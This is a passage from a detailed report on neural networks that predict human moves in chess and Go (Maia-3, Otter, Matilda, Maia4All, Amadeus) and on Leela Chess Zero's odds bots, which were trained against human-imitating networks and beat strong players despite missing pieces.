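The smallest version of Maia-3, without earlier positions, is 2 points ahead of Maia-2. Including earlier positions adds 1.4 points, and using a larger network adds another 1.7. Part of the initial 2-point lead may come from the data rather than the design, since Maia-3 learned from fast games like those in the test and Maia-2 learned from slower ones.

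No network could predict every human move, because the same person doesn't always make the same move in the same position. Monroe and colleagues think accuracy for weak and average players is levelling off at around 50% because those players are so inconsistent. A network can therefore be close to the best possible model of such players and still predict the wrong move half the time, provided it assigns the right probability to each move.

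### KataGo's human-trained network

The KataGo project did something similar for Go. In July 2024 it released a network trained on many human games, separate from the self-taught networks that make KataGo superhuman. Users set the rank of the player whose moves they want it to predict. Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, users can also ask for professional play from a particular year or for moves in handicap games.

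KataGo's release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, illustrate this with one position and an early version of the network. For a 20 kyu player, the network predicts that Black will follow White and play next to White's stone. For a 1 dan player, it favours moves that spoil the shape of White's stones locally. For a 9 dan player, its top prediction is a move that attacks one specific weak point, and KataGo's analysis also rates this move among the best.

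According to the project, developers could also use the network to estimate a player's rank. Suppose a player makes three moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 20%, 30% and 10% when set to 20 kyu, and 5%, 10% and 10% when set to 1 dan. The products are 0.006 and 0.0005, so if the two ranks were equally likely beforehand, 20 kyu is now twelve times as likely as 1 dan.

### How earlier moves reveal who is playing

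A network can learn to make such inferences by itself if it sees earlier moves but no ratings. Suppose there are two equally common types of player, and that a certain error tempts the weaker type 30% of the time and the stronger type 5%. Before the game starts, the best prediction is the average, 17.5%. If the player then makes the error once, the probability of the weaker type becomes

0.5 × 0.30 / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.86

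and the predicted chance of another such error is 0.86 × 30% + 0.14 × 5%, or about 26%.

| What the player has done | Probability of the weaker type | Predicted chance of the error next time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 17.5% |
| Made the error once | 0.86 | 26% |
| Made it twice in two chances | 0.97 | 29% |
| Avoided it once | 0.42 | 16% |
| Avoided it ten times | 0.05 | 6% |

Making this inference lowers the training loss, even though the training objective has no term for types of player. After one error, a network that still predicts 17.5% has an average loss of 0.60 the next time the error is possible, compared with 0.58 for a network that predicts 26%. The difference is small, but it recurs throughout the training data.

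Real games contain plenty of such evidence. Monroe and colleagues cite research showing that a few games are enough to identify individual players reliably. But a network that already receives the ratings has less to infer. If a label marks the player as the weaker type, the chance of the error is 30% whatever happened earlier. The network can then infer only what the rating leaves out, such as the player's style, plans or form that day.

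Knowing earlier moves improves predictions, though studies disagree on how much. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg raised Maia's accuracy by about 3 percentage points by giving it the previous twelve moves, six by each side. The original paper describes this input and measures its effect, although Monroe and colleagues list Maia as having no history. Tang and colleagues left history out of Maia-2 because they considered its effects "anecdotally small". Maia-3 gained 1.4 points from history, which suggests that Maia-2 would have been somewhat more accurate with it.

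The largest claim comes from Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, a preprint from August. Otter is a network of 15.3 million parameters that trained on 117 million Lichess games. It receives the position, both ratings, the last 20 moves and the clock. The clock enters as two fractions, the time remaining and the time added after each move, both divided by the starting time. Kumar S tested three versions on 1.1 million new positions:

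| Version of Otter | Moves matched |
|---|---|
| Position and ratings only | 47.6% |
| With the last 20 moves | 52.9% |
| With the last 20 moves and the clock | 55.2% |

Including the clock added 2.4 points, and the improvement appeared at every rating level. The clock provides information about the player's situation that no board position contains. Two players can face the same position after the same moves with very different amounts of time left, which makes this a modest real example of the earlier thought experiment with a rested and an exhausted player.

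The 5.2 points from history are harder to interpret, because much of the gain may have come from making up for a weak baseline. Otter scored 47.6% without history, well below the 53.3% that Maia-2 scored on its own test using only the position and the ratings. This casts doubt on Kumar S's conclusion that the main weakness of earlier networks was their reliance on the current position. The gain from history and clock together was largest, at 12.6 points, in the first five moves by each side, where most of the earlier moves can usually be worked out from the position. Otter's 2-point lead over Maia-2 is also uncertain, because Kumar S compared Otter's score with Maia-2's published figure, which was measured on different games.

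Earlier moves can improve a network's predictions even if it has inferred nothing about the player. The last move shows what has just come under attack and which part of the board is contested, and the few before it show a plan in progress. A person is likely to continue that plan whatever their skill. Maia-3 gained no more from 31 earlier positions than from seven, and Otter's accuracy fell by only 1.2 points when Kumar S cut its history from 20 moves to five. If these networks were gradually inferring more from a player's moves, a longer history should help more, especially since the rating already supplies what is easiest to learn about the player.

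Monroe and colleagues nevertheless think history probably helps by providing information about the player. They found the gain was greatest for weak players, whose choices vary most, but Otter's gain from history was nearly the same at every rating. Neither experiment separates what history reveals about the player's character from what it reveals about the plan on the board. A test could compare two games that reach the same position by the same last few moves, where the player blundered repeatedly early on in only one of them.

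### Looking for skill inside the network

Adam Karvonen looked for such an inference directly in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). He studied a language model trained only on chess moves written as text, with no picture of the board. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) reports that Karvonen showed the network nevertheless represents the board and uses that representation in its computations. Karvonen also probed the network for the players' skill and then altered its representations.

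If changing the network's representation of skill changes how well it plays, then the representation influences its choice of moves, which a probe alone can't show. This result still wouldn't show whether a network given a game full of bad moves represents a weak player or only keeps a running score of how good the moves have been. The two lead to the same predictions in most games, because the running score is also the best evidence of a player's skill.

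Litman's own experiment on Maia-3 shows how the network uses a rating. It can't show whether a network infers skill, because he supplies the rating himself. He left the weights unchanged, raised the rating input from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, and at each step removed each of the network's 128 attention heads (components that pass information between squares) in turn. He measured a head's contribution to a move by how much the move's score changed without that head.

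As the rating rose, the contributions shifted towards later layers. For a knight move that attacks king and queen at once, their average depth increased by 0.88 layers in an eight-layer network. The average depth also increased for quiet moves, and even for blunders that became less probable as the rating rose, so the shift doesn't simply reflect growing confidence in good moves. The rating evidently changes how the network computes its predictions, not just which of several finished predictions it selects.

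### A prediction is not a plan to win

Within the limits of their data, these networks contain much of the information about human play that AlphaZero lacks, including how players of different strength choose moves. Some also predict how long people think and when they resign. They are weaker at the extremes. Otter predicts too few blunders, and *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) finds that Maia-3 becomes less accurate for elite players. However, their training does not reward them for beating opponents.

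Suppose a trap would win against 80% of players rated 1100, but only 5% of them set it. A network that predicts these players well gives the trap a probability of 5%. Its prediction for the opponent's next turn may show that 80% would fall into the trap, and its value output may rate the resulting position highly. Neither affects the 5%, because the network is trained to predict what the player will do. Better data would make that figure more accurate without making the network more likely to set the trap.

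To exploit the prediction, a program needs a separate procedure that chooses its own moves based on their likely results. Allie's search partly does this by using the value output to look for stronger moves, but its designers tuned it to match people's strength, not to exploit their mistakes. The program that attacked KataGo went further, using a model of KataGo to predict its moves and choosing its own moves to win. A designer could use the same method with Maia-3 in place of KataGo's network, or use Maia-3 as a training opponent for a program that learns by trial and error.

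## How thin human data limits what the learned model covers

A program that plans with Maia-3's predictions, or trains against Maia-3, can learn about people only what Maia-3 has learned. Networks like it train on as many as 169 million games, but those games cover human play very unevenly. Few people play at the highest ratings, and few at any rating have long game histories. Any particular blunder is rare, and some kinds of position almost never arise in games between people.

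### Few people at the top

Maia-3's designers balanced its training data across 100-point rating bands, but put everyone rated 2600 or higher in a single band. As Carlson points out, this means all of elite chess supplies no more data than one ordinary band. Maia-3 accepts ratings above 2600 as input, but can respond to them erratically. In one middlegame position, the probability of its top move fell from 65% to 27% when Carlson raised both players' ratings to 3200, a change that the training data doesn't support.

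More games by elite human players are hard to find because programs play so many of the games at that level. Carlson excluded accounts that Lichess labels as engines or has flagged as cheats. At ratings of 3000 and above, these accounts had supplied between 76% and 98% of the raw positions, depending on the sample. Only 105 people remained in the test data at those ratings, and ten of them made 39% of the moves.

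Carlson's program, Matilda, adds engine search to Maia-3's predictions. It takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most probable, and Stockfish evaluates each of them. A small network then uses the evaluations to compute an adjustment δ(*a*) for each move, and the new probability is

*p*(*a*) ∝ *P*(*a*) · exp(δ(*a*))

where *P*(*a*) is Maia-3's probability. The formula resembles the one for anchored search in Diplomacy, but here training fits the adjustments to the moves that people made. Suppose Maia-3 gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and Stockfish finds that the first loses a piece. If the network has learned to answer such a finding with δ = −2 for that move and 0 for the others, the probabilities become 12%, 53% and 35%.

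| Rating | Raw positions from engines and flagged accounts | Moves matched by Maia-3 | Moves matched by Matilda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2800–2900 | 12–42% | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 59–77% | 59.8% | 64.1% |
| 3000 and above | 76–98% | 61.1% | 68.4% |

These figures include a small adjustment for each player's style and mix blitz games with slower ones, although Maia-3 learned only from blitz. In blitz alone, without the style adjustment, Matilda raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% for players rated 3000 and above, but by at most 0.2 percentage points for those between 2500 and 2800. Maia-3's accuracy at the top is only slightly lower than its 62.9% for players between 2700 and 2800, so the main evidence of its weakness there is the size of Matilda's improvement.

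Matilda's training data also included elite games that Maia-3's didn't, which could have caused the improvement. To check, Carlson trained two smaller-scale versions on the same games, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. At ratings of 3000 and above, the version with the evaluations had an average loss 10.1% lower than Maia-3's, while the version without them had a loss only about 0.5% lower.

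The evaluations helped most in positions where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was at least a pawn worse than the best candidate and the player chose Stockfish's top move instead. There they cut the loss by 41%. Players rated 3000 or higher avoided such bad moves 83% of the time. This suggests that the network lacked calculation, since it predicts a move in one pass without working through the replies, whereas elite players evidently check them. But the experiment doesn't rule out that more games could make up for this, because Maia-3's own weights stayed fixed and only the small added network was trained on the extra data.

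Some of the 105 players might also have used an engine without Lichess noticing, which would be another reason Stockfish predicts their moves well. Carlson's Go experiment makes it less likely that cheating is the full explanation. Adding search to KataGo's human-trained network reduced the loss by 1.8% for professionals in 2014 and 2015, when no program could have helped them, and by 2.2% for professionals in 2025. For strong amateurs on KGS, the group AlphaGo imitated, search made almost no difference.

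Search can also make predictions less accurate if training doesn't determine how much the model relies on it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search to Maia, which made it worse at predicting club players' moves. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) built models of 16 chess champions from Maia-2. Accuracy fell from 45.5% to 26.3% when a search of 100 simulations chose the moves.

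Even in Matilda, the engine's evaluations increased the prediction loss by about 4% when the player didn't choose the engine's top move. The evaluations improve predictions of elite players' best moves but worsen predictions of their other moves, including the mistakes that an opponent would want to know about.

### Few games by any one person

Any one player has far fewer recorded games than all the players at a given rating combined. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) further trained a separate copy of a Maia network on the games of each of 400 players. They compared each personal network with the ordinary Maia network for the nearest rating.

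| Games by the player | Ordinary Maia | Personal network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

When trained on 1,000 of a player's games, the personal network predicted that player's moves less well than a network trained on none of them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect overfitting. For example, the network may predict that a move the player happened to try twice will recur.

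Playing 5,000 games would take a typical player about 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many, according to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025). The paper's system, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games from a new player because it first learns from other players how individuals differ.

1. The researchers choose very active players at every rating level as prototypes. They continue Maia-2's training on these players' games, but replace the shared list of numbers for each rating band with a separate list for each prototype.
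2. A second network reads the new player's games and finds the prototypes whose play is most similar. A weighted average of their lists becomes the new player's starting list.
3. Training on the new player's games then adjusts only this list and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

With 20 games per player, accuracy rose from Maia-2's 51.5% to 53.2%. Without the prototypes, training on the same 20 games reached only 51.9%. Letting all the weights change, instead of freezing the rest of the network, made accuracy slightly lower with 20 games but slightly higher with 500, which is consistent with overfitting when there are few games.

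Tang and colleagues call this 250 times more data-efficient than the earlier method because it gains about 1.8 points from 20 games, while the earlier method needs 5,000 games for a similar gain. That comparison counts only the new player's games and leaves out the prototypes' records of up to about 2,500 games each. The test players were also active players whose records the researchers cut short, rather than actual newcomers, and casual players may resemble the prototypes less.

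Personal models improve predictions less for the best players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' early attempts at personal networks for grandmasters didn't bring comparable improvements, and personal lists raised Sogliuzzo and colleagues' accuracy for champions only from 45.0% to 45.5%. Strong players more often choose the objectively best move, which leaves less for a personal model to add. Carlson found the same pattern among club players, where a style adjustment helped about five times as much for those rated 1000–1250 as for those rated 2250–2500.

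### Mistakes that seldom occur

To exploit people, a program must predict their mistakes. Kumar S reports that Otter systematically under-predicts blunders, and attributes this to their rarity, which gives them little weight in the training loss. He says the network is trained to predict the most common human move.

Rarity alone doesn't explain under-prediction, though, because the training loss also rewards accurate probabilities for bad moves. If 20% of players make a blunder and some better move is more common, a network with perfect probabilities won't rank the blunder first, so it would seem to miss the mistake if judged only by its top choices. Showing real under-prediction would require adding up the probabilities the network gives to blunders and comparing the total with the number that people made. Kumar S gives no such figure.

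It is hard to learn which positions cause mistakes when mistakes are rare. Suppose people blunder 2% of the time in one kind of position and 4% in another. In 100 examples of each, the expected counts are two blunders and four, a difference that chance could easily produce or reverse. In 2,000 examples of each, they are 40 and 80, which is a clear difference. A network trained on too few examples will tend to give both kinds of position similar blunder probabilities, so an exploiter using it would have no reason to steer towards the second kind.

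Blunders are common, even though any particular one is rare. McIlroy-Young and colleagues count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, and about 35% of the moves in their data qualify. Their personal networks predicted blunders less accurately than good moves, but still predicted them better than ordinary Maia did. They also used 100 games to identify a player from a pool of 400, by checking whose personal network predicted the moves best. This method identified the right player 98.3% of the time using all moves and 98.9% using only blunders. So game records contain a good deal of information about a particular person's mistakes, at least for people with thousands of recorded games.

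### Situations people avoid

Some situations are missing from the records because people know to avoid them. Suppose a crude early attack quickly beats anyone who doesn't know the defence, but every serious player does. Serious players then don't try the attack, so their games contain almost no examples of it or of the defence. A network trained only on these games may lose to an attack that any of the people it imitates would defeat.

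A network that imitates experts learns only part of what they have worked out. If they considered an attack and rejected it, the network learns not to play it, but it can't learn the replies that made them reject it, because those aren't in the game records. Self-play has an advantage here, because early versions of the program try such attacks and later versions learn to punish them. Tree search also examines moves that are never played. But AlphaGo Zero also trained only on positions from its own games, and KataGo's ring weakness shows that self-play can leave large gaps in what a program learns.

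A network can handle positions that weren't in its training data. Thirty moves into a game, counting both sides, only 0.02% of the positions in McIlroy-Young and colleagues' tests had also occurred in training, yet the personal networks kept their advantage over ordinary Maia. Networks have more difficulty with positions unlike anything in the records. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) point out in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that training against a simulated human tends to lead a program to such positions, because it rewards the program for reaching situations in which the human model behaves wrongly.

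### How small errors compound

An imitation network's own moves can also lead it into unfamiliar positions. It trains only on positions from human games, but when it plays, one odd move can produce a position that people rarely reach. The network has less training data for such positions, so it is more likely to make another odd move.

A result by Ross and Bagnell limits how bad this can get. Suppose that in positions typical of human games, the network makes a move no person would make with probability ε, and that each such move costs at most 1. In a game of *T* moves, the chance that the first bad move comes at any particular turn is at most ε. In the worst case, every move from then on is bad too, which costs at most *T*. Adding this up over the *T* turns at which the trouble could start gives

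expected extra cost ≤ *T* · ε · *T* = ε*T*²

If the network stayed in familiar positions whatever it did, it would make only ε*T* bad moves on average. The table compares these cases for ε = 1%. In the second row, a bad move is followed by another three times in four, and otherwise the network returns to familiar positions.

| Expected number of bad moves | 40 moves | 80 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Positions always familiar | 0.4 | 0.8 |
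| Recovers one time in four | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Never recovers | 7.2 | 25.3 |
| Bound, ε*T*² | 16 | 64 |

When a game is twice as long, the bound on errors is four times as high, but a network that can recover makes only about twice as many errors. Chess networks probably recover often, since a slightly odd move usually leads to a position that people could have reached some other way. Allie played thousands of full games against people at close to the intended strength, although the version that came closest also used search.

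An experiment in Overcooked shows that a model can fail at a whole game even when its error per step looks small. Yang and colleagues used a simulated human, partly fitted to data from real people, to produce one game in each of 40 kitchens. They trained an imitation network on half of these games and tested it with a copy of itself in five new kitchens. It started on the tasks but then got stuck, and it never delivered a soup. Yet it predicted the simulated human's individual actions about as well as other networks that completed deliveries.

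Compounding is only part of the explanation. The simulated human, like real players, waits around 55% of the time because the game runs faster than people act. The network achieved its low loss largely by assigning too high a probability to waiting. A player that waits slightly too often at every step can fail to finish anything, but this barely changes the average loss per step.

### Starting from optimal behaviour

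The networks that did deliver soup began imitation with the weights of a network trained by self-play in a huge variety of kitchens. An imitation network normally begins with random weights, so it must use its human data to learn how the game works as well as how people play it. Yang and colleagues chose self-play weights because they assume that people usually act more like an optimal player than like a random one. The network then needs the scarce human data only to learn how people differ from a near-optimal player.

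This brought the network's score in the new kitchens much closer to the simulated human's, using the same 20 games. Training only the last layer during imitation helped a little more, particularly in the harder kitchens. The researchers also trained agents to cooperate with each human model, then paired these agents with the simulated human. Those trained with the improved models scored highest in almost every kitchen, though sometimes only slightly. An agent trained with the plain imitation network did worse than one trained by self-play alone, without any human model.

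Yang and colleagues didn't test this with real people. Overcooked also suits the method, because they found that human players differ from self-play agents mainly in speed and hardly in strategy. The data can correct the network only for behaviour that it contains, so in other situations the network will presumably still behave much like the self-play agent it started as. A simulated Go player built this way could follow the rules and use basic tactics from the start, but if its data contained no threats, it would probably respond to one by playing a good move. AlphaGo's copies already respond this way, so AlphaGo would learn nothing new about intimidation from such an opponent.

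### Amadeus: games between people whose models never saw them meet

It is easier to test how far a model of a person carries over to new situations when there are real games to compare with. In *Amadeus* (September 2026), Hanna tested this on eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. He set aside all 1,609 games they had played against one another, between 25 and 131 for each of the 28 pairs. He trained a network of Maia-3's type from scratch on other people's games, so that none of the withheld games could leak in. He then fitted a model of each of the eight from their games against outsiders, and had the models play each other.

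Hanna compared two ways of building these models. The first replaces the network's rating input with a list of numbers learned for that player. The second keeps the rating and adjusts the scores of the five most probable moves to suit the player. For each pair, the models played 10,000 games, and Hanna measured how far the results and the openings were from those of the real games. The measure, total variation distance, is

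½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

where *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the shares of outcome *x* in the real and simulated games. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If one player really wins 30% of games, draws 50% and loses 20%, and the simulation gives 40%, 45% and 15%, the distance is ½(0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10.

| | Same elite model for both players | Personal model for each | Expected from small samples alone |
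|---|---|---|---|
| Results, first method | 0.164 | 0.150 | 0.107 |
| Results, second method | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.105 |
| Openings, first method | 0.554 | 0.537 | 0.381 |
| Openings, second method | 0.555 | 0.437 | 0.319 |

A few dozen real games give only a rough picture of a pair, so some distance would remain even if the personal models were exactly right. The last column shows this distance on average. It makes the distances of around 0.5 less alarming, but it also makes the best result harder to interpret. For openings under the second method, this expected distance was 0.381 with the shared model and 0.319 with personal models. About half of the improvement from 0.555 to 0.437 might therefore come from predicted openings that are easier to compare with a small sample.

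A separate test gives stronger evidence that the second method learned about individuals. Hanna tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight personal models to the eight players. Under the second method, the correct assignment matched the real openings best but ranked only 8,096th for results. Under the first method, the correct assignment ranked 143rd for results. After seeing these findings, Hanna combined the two methods and obtained distances of 0.152 for results and 0.444 for openings, close to the better method in each case.

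Openings are probably the easiest habit to carry over. A player who likes the Sicilian Defence against outsiders will often choose it against Carlsen too, and a model can reproduce this without any information about how the two players affect each other. Hanna can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from imperfect models of individuals and how much from factors specific to a pair of players, such as a grudge or preparation for a particular rival. The models also can't resign or agree to a draw.

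The simulated games also don't show whether errors compound, because Hanna used Stockfish to limit them. Before each move, the program multiplied each candidate's probability by exp(−2*c*/100), where *c* is how much worse the move is than the best candidate, in hundredths of a pawn. A move one pawn worse had its weight divided by about 7.4. This kept the models playing at an elite level, but it also suppressed any blunders they had learned.

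### What AlphaGo could have inferred

Game records in general can reveal more about players than the LessWrong commenter who blames AlphaGo's data suggests. One of the commenter's two claims was that records of strong players' games contain very little from which to build a model of humans. McIlroy-Young and colleagues could pick a player out of 400 from their moves, though much of this depended on openings. With 100 games, accuracy fell from 98% to 55% when they excluded the first 30 moves of each game (15 per side). AlphaGo's imitation network received less information about its players, since they came from a narrow band of ranks and its input didn't identify them.

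The other claim was that AlphaGo generalises far too poorly to infer what the data leaves out. How well a network generalises depends on what it has to infer. Imitation networks generalise well to new positions of a familiar kind. With a new person, the method makes a large difference. Continued training on 1,000 games made predictions worse, while Tang and colleagues improved them with 20 games. This supports the idea that a better learner could have learned more from the KGS games than AlphaGo did, at least about skill and style. Hanna's models carried some habits over to new opponents, but those opponents were still playing ordinary chess.

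Inferring fear from records of ordinary moves is much harder, and none of these experiments tested it. The commenter's doubt is most plausible here, because a network that needs special methods to learn one player's habits from 20 games is unlikely to predict which players would resign in response to a threat if nobody made one in the games it was trained on.

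## Training against imitations of people: Leela's odds games

Volunteers working with Leela Chess Zero, the open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, have built chess programs that start without a knight, a rook or the queen and still beat many strong players. Anyone can play these odds bots on Lichess, where they had played more than a million games by December 2025. The volunteers trained several of the bots' networks against networks that imitate human play, which makes the bots the closest real test of the LessWrong commenter's prediction that training against a simulated human would teach a program to exploit people.

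### Why ordinary engines play odds games badly

An ordinary engine evaluates moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply strongly. When it plays without a queen, it therefore rates every move as an almost certain loss and has to choose between moves on tiny differences. Suppose it can either exchange a pair of rooks or start a messy attack. Against a copy of itself, it would score 0.4% after the exchange and 0.2% after the attack, because the copy would find the defence. Against a club player, it might score 5% after the exchange and 25% after the attack, but it would still exchange rooks.

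Joshi (2025) reports in *Search-contempt* that before 2023 even the best engines couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds. The developers changed this by first setting the engine to play as if its opponent were weaker, and later training networks on odds games against human-like opponents.

### Contempt

Leela's network estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The contempt setting adjusts these probabilities for a game between unequal players, as Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains. The user enters the rating difference between the two sides and a calibration rating from which the program estimates how accurately they play. A difference of 250 points, the value first suggested for knight odds, corresponds to an expected score of about 81% in a game without a handicap.

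The project launched its first bot, LeelaKnightOdds, with this feature in November 2023 (Leela Chess Zero, *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*, 2023). The settings changed several times in the following months. Kaufman's *Update on "LeelaKnightOdds"* (2023) gives the December values, and Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives those from early 2024.

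| Settings for knight odds | Contempt | Calibration rating |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 250 | 2700 |
| December 2023 | 1000 | 3700 |
| Early 2024 | 450 | 3300 |

The contempt values aren't directly comparable, because the same value has less effect when the calibration rating is higher, according to Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024).

The contempt setting represents only how much weaker the opponent is. It changes the evaluations but not the policy network, so the search still starts with the replies a strong player would choose. The developers therefore recommended searching at least 10,000 positions per move for the setting to have its intended effect.

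Even so, contempt worked well. In early 2024 the Leela Chess Zero project estimated the knight-odds bot's strength on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, at about 2630 in games of at least five minutes plus five seconds a move, and at 2700 in blitz. In games of one minute plus one second a move, the bot won 178, drew two and lost none against players with an average rating of 2560. The estimates are rough because few of its opponents had FIDE ratings above 2500.

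Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that the network's play deteriorated quickly as more pieces were removed, especially bishops. The network seemed to "hallucinate" that the missing bishops were still on the board, and it neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence caused. It had learned from ordinary chess, where a player is rarely down a bishop in the opening without compensation.

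### What the networks trained against

In 2024 the developers began to fine-tune Leela's networks, which means they continued training existing networks on new games. According to Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024), the new games for knight odds were between Leela with contempt and an engine "emulating strong human play".

The most detailed account comes from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers and tunes their settings, in the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, started in December 2025. He says the project first used human-like networks made by others (Maia 1900, Maia 2200, Elite 1 and Elite 2), and that some project members then made their own. Different odds networks trained on between 100,000 and 500,000 games, while starting from random weights would have taken millions.

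Kolby McGowan, who generated games for queen, rook and two-knight odds, explains in the same thread that Leela always plays White, with a piece missing, and the human-like network always plays Black. The trained network therefore learns odds play for White and human play for Black, and its search can look for moves that people are likely to miss how to refute.

| Handicap | Network in the bot | Training opponent |
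|---|---|---|
| Knight | Fine-tuned in 2024 | Engine emulating strong human play |
| Rook | The same network, also trained for rook odds | Human-like network |
| Queen | Its own, replaced twice in 2025 | Human-like network |
| Two knights | Its own | Human-like network |
| Queen for knight | A rook-odds network | None with this handicap |

For the original queen-odds network, the only evidence is Kaufman's general description of how the project generates games. Neither he nor McGowan says which human-like network was used to train which bot. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* likewise believes that the training opponents were Maia networks, and adds that the bots don't use Maia during search. This fits McGowan's account, in which the odds network itself learns to predict the human-like side.

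An odds network learns to play each colour differently, whereas AlphaZero's network treats both sides alike. Kaufman (2025) reports in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that, at three minutes plus two seconds a move, players needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to break even with the queen-odds bot when it played White, but only 2607 when it played Black, a colour it had never trained for. The training may explain only part of this 160-point gap, since the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that colour usually makes a difference of about 100 points in odds games.

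### The opponent limited to 40 positions

In the same discussion, Kaufman blames the queen-odds bot's occasional blunders on a limit of 40 nodes, or positions searched, for its opponent. This is almost certainly a setting used during play, because the bots had switched about two months earlier to a new search, called search-contempt, which has such a limit. The remark therefore doesn't show that the network trained against a weakened engine instead of an imitation of people.

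Joshi, who invented the method, changes only how the search handles the opponent's turns:

1. At each such turn, the search explores replies in the usual way until it has made a fixed number of visits, for example 40.
2. It then freezes the shares of visits that the replies have received.
3. On every later visit, it draws a reply at random according to those shares, however good or bad the replies turn out to be.

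Suppose Leela considers a trap that scores 80% if the opponent falls for it but only 5% if the opponent finds the right reply. After 40 visits, 30 have gone to the right reply and 10 to the mistake. If the search freezes these shares, the trap is worth 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 80%, or about 24%. An ordinary search would keep shifting visits towards the right reply. If 99% of them ended up there, the trap would be worth about 6%, and Leela would choose a quiet move worth 10% instead.

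This explains an odd result in Joshi's experiments. At queen odds against a fixed opponent, ordinary search got worse if it ran for too long:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

A longer ordinary search improves both Leela's moves and the replies it predicts, until it has found an answer to every trap it could set. Search-contempt keeps the predicted replies weak while Leela's own moves improve. Joshi says it raised the bots' ratings against people online by about 150 points, enough to turn an even score into about 70%.

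The frozen replies can also be too weak, and Leela then plays moves that any competent player would see how to refute. McGowan says that the bots now divide their search between ordinary exploration, which catches most such blunders, and sampling from the frozen replies. He has also suggested letting a human-like network run a small search of its own at each of the opponent's turns, an idea borrowed from the program that attacked KataGo.

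### Results against people

The trained networks did well even before search-contempt. In 2024 the knight-odds network played 18 unofficial games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, winning fourteen, drawing two and losing two. According to Marcogio9, the best earlier engine result at those odds and that speed was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses in matches with grandmasters.

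Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2 to Leela at knight odds in 2025. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he then lost at rook odds too, with two wins, five draws and seven losses. He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games at rook odds, played at a much slower speed on 29 November 2025. The people had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a home computer. Players could earn prize money for wins and draws, and the organisers met them in person, which ruled out cheating. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five against players with an average FIDE rating of 2166, a performance rating of 2321. Many of the players were children or young adults whose ratings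 may lag behind their strength, so Leela's true performance may have been higher.

In March 2026 the project offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore a bot over 30 consecutive blitz games in which the bot started without its queen and the player without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, after which the organisers added one second per move. Players with international titles and one very strong national master then played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong outscored the bot, by 20 points to 14. The next best, Felix Xie, scored 25 to 32, and nobody else came close.

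This bot had no network for that handicap and used the rook-odds network instead. That network must have learned something that carries over to other imbalances, rather than traps that work only when a rook is missing.

The million online games are less reliable evidence than these matches. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that the records overstate the bots' strength, because players who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who lose keep trying. People may also copy the bot's fast pace and play worse than usual. The post's author adds in the comments that people may resign early, since the games are unrated and the bot always accepts a rematch.

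### How the bots play

The bots avoid exchanging pieces even when they have to retreat to do so. In one example from *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, Leela moves a knight backwards rather than allow a trade. An equally strong opponent would probably punish the retreat, but people often don't. The article also shows Leela choosing pawn structures that few people have experience with.

In the queen-for-knight games, the bot often aimed for closed positions, where locked pawns leave few ways through. Its human opponents then struggled to make progress without giving back some of their extra material. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, which was a serious problem for players with three minutes on the clock.

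The bots sometimes give up more material. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, writing about the version that relied on contempt, says that keeping up the tension matters much more in odds chess than playing the best moves, and that doing so may mean losing a few extra pawns.

In Jerusalem, Leela Chess Zero found that most of the bot's wins came from deep complications that master-strength players can usually solve given enough time. Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious error by its opponent made the game close, then usually won because the opponent made further small errors. People who lost scored up to 92% on Lichess's accuracy measure, while nobody won with less than 97%. The five people who won did so by simplifying into winning endgames.

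### A model of people, or of weaker players?

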